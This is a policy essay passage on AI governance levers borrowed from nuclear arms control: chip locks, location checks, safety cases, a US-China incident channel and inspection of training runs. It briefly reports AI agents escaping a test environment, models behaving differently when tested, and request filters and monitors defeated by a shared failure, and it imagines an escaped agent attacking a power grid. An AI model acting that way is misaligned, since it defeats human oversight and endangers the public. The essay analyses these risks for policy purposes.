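The most important decision about a company's unreleased model is therefore whether and how to release it. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that such decisions can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction, and that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international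 frameworks.

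## Technical levers available for governing AI

Engineers reduced nuclear risk with locks, warheads that fail safely, warning systems and instruments for checking compliance with treaties. Researchers and officials have proposed an AI counterpart for each. By December 2026, companies were selling some components of these counterparts, but no international agreement used them to check whether a government was complying.

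### Locks on chips

Jason Matheny, who became president of RAND in 2022, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI." The phrase suggests a code that someone in authority must enter before a dangerous system can run. Most proposals put the lock in the chips rather than the model, because people can copy model weights, and a thief with an unlocked copy would not need the code.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or server that limits its use or reports on it. Some of the components are already on the market. With secure boot, a chip runs only software that carries an approved digital signature. Confidential Computing, which Nvidia offers on its AI chips, runs a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that some versions of these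 features are commonplace because they improve cybersecurity.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go further. A secure processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with, and an enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI. Baker and colleagues write that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

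Chip locks differ most from weapon locks in whom they restrain. A permissive action link (PAL) restrains a government's own soldiers and its allies. The government owns the weapon, guards it and can send troops to recover it. A chip lock restrains a customer or a rival, who keeps the chip in their own building and can take it apart in a laboratory. The last and hardest of the four aims that Wiesner set out for Kennedy in 1962 dealt with this kind of access. It was to make a weapon useless to an organized group that had seized it.

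The Pentagon expects a permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon, only to delay a group that has seized the weapon until American forces arrive. Nobody will come to recover a smuggled chip, but delay still has some value because chips become obsolete. A chip lock that took three years to break would leave the smuggler with old hardware, although better training methods would let him do more with it.

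Customers can also refuse to buy locked chips, much as Pakistani officials distrusted American devices that might contain a kill switch. China is already developing its own chips. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced model they could buy under license. He also guessed that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind." If locks speed up the switch to Chinese chips, they will mostly restrain customers who were less of a worry.

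A lock that can switch off a foreign data center also gives whoever controls it a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would in effect apply the two-person rule to governments.

The closest counterpart to a PAL would restrain an AI company's own staff. The company could require several people to approve before anyone decrypts the weights of an unreleased model or connects it to the internet. Because the company would own the lock, the model and the building, it could notice tampering quickly. But it could also leave the lock switched off to save time, as the Air Force allegedly did with the Minuteman codes.

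### Checking where a chip is

A location check is a simpler kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, and the closest to becoming a legal requirement. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers away.

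If a chip returns a signed answer to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of a request, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, so it cannot be in mainland China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a chip's answer to make it seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

The method is much less conclusive near a border. If a chip answers a server in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds, it could be up to 300 kilometers away, a range that reaches into southern China. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another computer near the server could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue. Giving every chip its own key would make large-scale fraud more expensive, because a smuggler would have to extract each key separately.

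Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals, but it could also accept periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly objects that a customer who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out first. American and Soviet negotiators had the same problem with missiles, so the INF Treaty provided for visits at short notice.

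The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

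Nvidia then announced that it would require some smaller foreign customers that rent out computing power to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This is good evidence that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, who control the machines and have a strong incentive to interfere with the software.

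By early November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defense act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed sources told Eastland that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed in early December to keep it in the final text (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the act, as it has every year for half a century.

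A location check does not show who is using the chip, so it cannot stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill in the same package, has similar provisions and would also block sales to China of chips one generation better than the H200 for at least 18 months. Governments would have to enforce the remote-access rules mainly through cloud companies' checks on their customers.

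### Safety cases in place of tested failure rates

Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) relies on measurable physical properties, such as the temperatures at which its weak and strong links fail. Sandia's engineers could test the parts separately and calculate how the weapon would behave in accidents they had never observed.

AI developers have no such table of failure temperatures. The main proposal for filling the gap is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in 2024 and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

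- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Safeguards around the model would stop it from causing one.
- The model could cause one but will behave well.
- Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe, an argument meant for much more powerful models.

The first two resemble Sandia's principles. A model without dangerous abilities is like a warhead whose weak link has already failed, and safeguards serve the same purpose as the barriers around the firing circuit. Good behavior is the hardest of the four to test, and it has no counterpart in a warhead, which cannot choose what to do.

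AI models are much easier to test than warheads because testers can run the same model as often as they like. Confirming a failure rate of one in a million takes roughly 3 million trials, which Sandia could never have run on warheads. At 1,000 words per conversation and $15 per million words, a developer could run 3 million test conversations for $45,000.

But a widely used model needs a much lower failure rate. If people hold 100 million conversations with it every day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. Keeping the expected number below one a year would require a rate below 1 in 36.5 billion. Demonstrating that rate would take about 110 billion test conversations and cost about $1.6 billion. Long tasks that a model carries out by itself cost far more to test than conversations do.

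The tests must also resemble real use. Some users try thousands of phrasings until one gets past a safeguard, whereas the damage a fire does to a bomb involves no such deliberate search for weaknesses. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

Developers can add several safeguards, such as a filter on requests and a model that monitors the answers. As with a warhead's two strong links, the second safeguard adds much less protection if one cause can defeat both. Shared failures could easily be more common in AI, because developers may train both safeguards on similar data and attackers will look for requests that defeat both.

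A safety case is useful even without a reliable number, because writing one requires stating the assumptions behind it. Early warhead designers left some important assumptions untested for years, such as how soldered joints would behave in a fire. In 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment that their developers had considered closed. A safety case for that test would have had to state why the environment was closed, and outside reviewers could have challenged that reasoning before the agents got out. It could also list changes that would invalidate the argument, such as giving the model new tools.

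Scher and Thiergart think that international approval of safety cases might be the ideal rule for advanced AI, but they built their own proposals around limits on computing power because they considered the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might prove that a model scored below some limit on a test without anyone knowing whether staying below that limit would prevent a disaster. Until the understanding of AI safety improves, a regulator can use a safety case to expose weak reasoning, but not to show that a model meets a limit like Walske's one in a million.

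### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, around Xi's visit to the White House, to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI. American officials had proposed the notification mechanism shortly before, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

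In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the plan includes no verification or enforcement and does not limit what either country may build. The Cold War hotline did not limit weapons either. Lonergan classes the plan as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and not as arms control.

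In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivals can share test procedures more easily than a safeguard built into a particular system, but the procedures can still be sensitive. For example, a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon also indicates which steps are difficult. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27.

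Many other issues competed for attention during the week of the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American chip rules of November 16, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later, Trump and Xi reached their understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

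A working channel could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and attacks a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might think it was deliberate. A quick message could stop them from retaliating by explaining that the agent was American, that nobody had ordered the attack, and that engineers were shutting it down. The reassurance to Moscow on September 11, 2001 had a similar purpose.

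Unlike the nuclear warning system, however, the AI channel has no sensors behind it. Satellites and radars detect a missile whether or not the other side reports it, but the victim of a cyberattack often cannot tell whether an AI agent, a criminal or a government caused the damage. The channel therefore depends on the country at fault to admit what happened, possibly before its own government knows. The military that ran each end of the hotline also controlled the missiles, whereas AI incidents are likely to start inside private companies.

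The text Lonergan quotes from the American announcement does not define an incident or say how soon a government must report one. The undelivered notice of the Norwegian rocket and the slow American reply to Brezhnev showed that those details matter. A notice of an AI incident would have to reach the people who defend computer networks, probably within hours.

### How inspectors could check a training run

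In 2023 Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of the RAND paper, cautiously concluded from the history of nuclear arms control that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. This preparation meant developing ways to check chips without revealing secrets and building an incomplete verification system that governments could quickly expand once they wanted to.

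The 2025 RAND paper describes a verification system in which inspectors would check that declared work matched the developer's claims and that the resulting models had the required properties. They would also check that known data centers did no undeclared work and that nobody ran a hidden data center. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller users would not be inspected.

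Daley, who writes on arms control and AI, describes a possible agreement that can be used to test these ideas. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. National laws would require companies to keep records, and a joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's progress but would not limit it.

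**Counting the chips.** Inspectors would start with a register that tracks chips from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips while developers can spread training over many sites. Inspectors could then visit data centers, check serial numbers and install cameras. These steps require access but no new technology. If a center declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing or fake, a random check of 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

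**Tamper-evident logs.** A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an AI developer gives inspectors the latest hash every day, they can detect any later change to an old entry because the hashes will no longer match. But the log cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written, just as the error check NORAD added could not catch a mistake that was already in the message.

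To test whether a developer's training records are true, inspectors can recompute samples of the training run. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in each interval. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculation from the saved copy at the start of each one, and compare the result with the next copy. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them, recomputing 30 has about a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one and takes 3 percent of the original computation.

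Exact comparison is difficult because chips round their results, and small differences in the order of operations can change the last digits. Inspectors must therefore allow some difference, which a cheater may try to exploit. The developer may also design code and data to pass a partial check, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. The recomputing also needs a data center that both governments trust not to leak the code, data and weights, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

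**Accounting for the remaining time.** Inspectors also have to rule out a second, secret run on the same chips. They can draw up a balance like the one for plutonium:

unexplained = (chips × days) − verified chip-days

A data center with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If inspectors verify how 95 percent of them were used, 450,000 remain unexplained. The hypothetical model in the last section took 30,000 chips 96 days to train, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so the unexplained chip-days are about a sixth of what a secret copy would require. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three each year, it would fall to about 320,000 chip-days after two years, and the unexplained 450,000 would be enough to train the copy.

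A developer could also hide work by understating how efficiently its chips run. If the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed and the records show 30 percent, a quarter of the recorded time was free for other work. Power meters may help, but researchers still need to establish how fast a given job can run and how much power it should draw.

**Limiting the network.** Some data centers are used only to run AI models for customers, and inspectors could make them nearly useless for large training runs by restricting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else.

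Suppose the slow link carries 10 megabits a second. Sending out 100,000 words a second would take about half its capacity, while sending one update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take more than nine days. Even if the groups exchanged updates only once every 100 steps in a run of 100,000 steps, sending them would take about 25 years, but compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut that to about three months. Limiting the link this way would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

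Whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work need the least preparation, and they can reveal violations that no device was set up to detect. Their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A secret training run on tens of thousands of chips probably needs many participants, but a government can threaten them and their families to keep them quiet.

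The two reports reach similar conclusions about readiness. Baker and colleagues think it is possible to build six largely independent layers of checks, but expect that a cheater could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. They relied partly on 18 expert interviews, and their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Scher and Thiergart write that most of their methods need years of development, although inspectors with physical access could often do without new technology. A University of Oxford team was more optimistic in 2025, judging that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances.

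| Lever | Available or agreed by December 2026 | Still proposed or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Chip locks | Secure boot and Confidential Computing | FlexHEG processors; locks that withstand a state's laboratories |
| Location checks | Nvidia's tracking software; physical counts | Signed answers from chips whose owner wants to cheat |
| Safety cases | Long use in other industries | Agreed standards of evidence for advanced AI |
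| Incident channel | US-Chinese agreement to create one | Reporting rules; a record in a real crisis |
| Tamper-evident logs | The cryptographic method | Logs from AI chips that a rival government accepts |
| Recomputing samples | The basic procedure | A data center both sides trust; tests that catch fake data |
| Network limits | Most of the equipment | Proof against compressed or infrequent updates |
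| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Effectiveness inside a secretive state |

### The secrets that each check exposes

Daley's main warning is that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's argument that access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses, and he expects this trade-off to recur with AI. Governments will limit access to protect secrets, which will leave some doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement will cite that doubt to demand more access. He also expects better AI tools for analyzing the evidence to catch more violations and extract more secrets from the same data.

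Even a sparse log that lists only a training run's start date, number of chips and total computation could let a rival estimate how powerful the next model will be and when the company will finish it. Power readings taken to catch hidden work might also reveal something about the training method.

The trade-off is less severe if engineers can build checks that disclose only whether a state is complying. The Princeton test for warheads was an attempt at this, and Confidential Computing could serve the same purpose for AI. Approved software would examine a model in the protected area and report only the result, while a hash of the weights would show that the company had deployed the same model. Current chips may not protect the secrets against a determined state. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment, and the same problem stalled work on the information barrier for warheads in 2002.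 Whether Daley is right therefore depends partly on unfinished engineering.

Better chips would not answer the other part of his argument, which concerns motives. Warning is attractive to both countries if neither expects a small lead in AI to last. A government that thought a lead would give it a lasting monopoly would see little reason to let a rival watch its progress, though the weaker side would welcome the arrangement. The superpowers accepted missile limits once they were roughly equal and knew that neither could escape retaliation, a position that countries racing to develop AI may never reach.

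Scher and Thiergart also describe a future in which such an agreement is unnecessary. If export controls and strong security kept the most advanced AI inside the United States, the US government could regulate it by domestic law, at least for a while. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 makes this future look less likely than it did when they wrote in 2024. Many of the same tools would also help a national regulator, which has to check what a company trained and on how many chips. American regulators could try out recomputing and tamper-evident logs on domestic companies first, without waiting for China to agree or admitting foreign inspectors.
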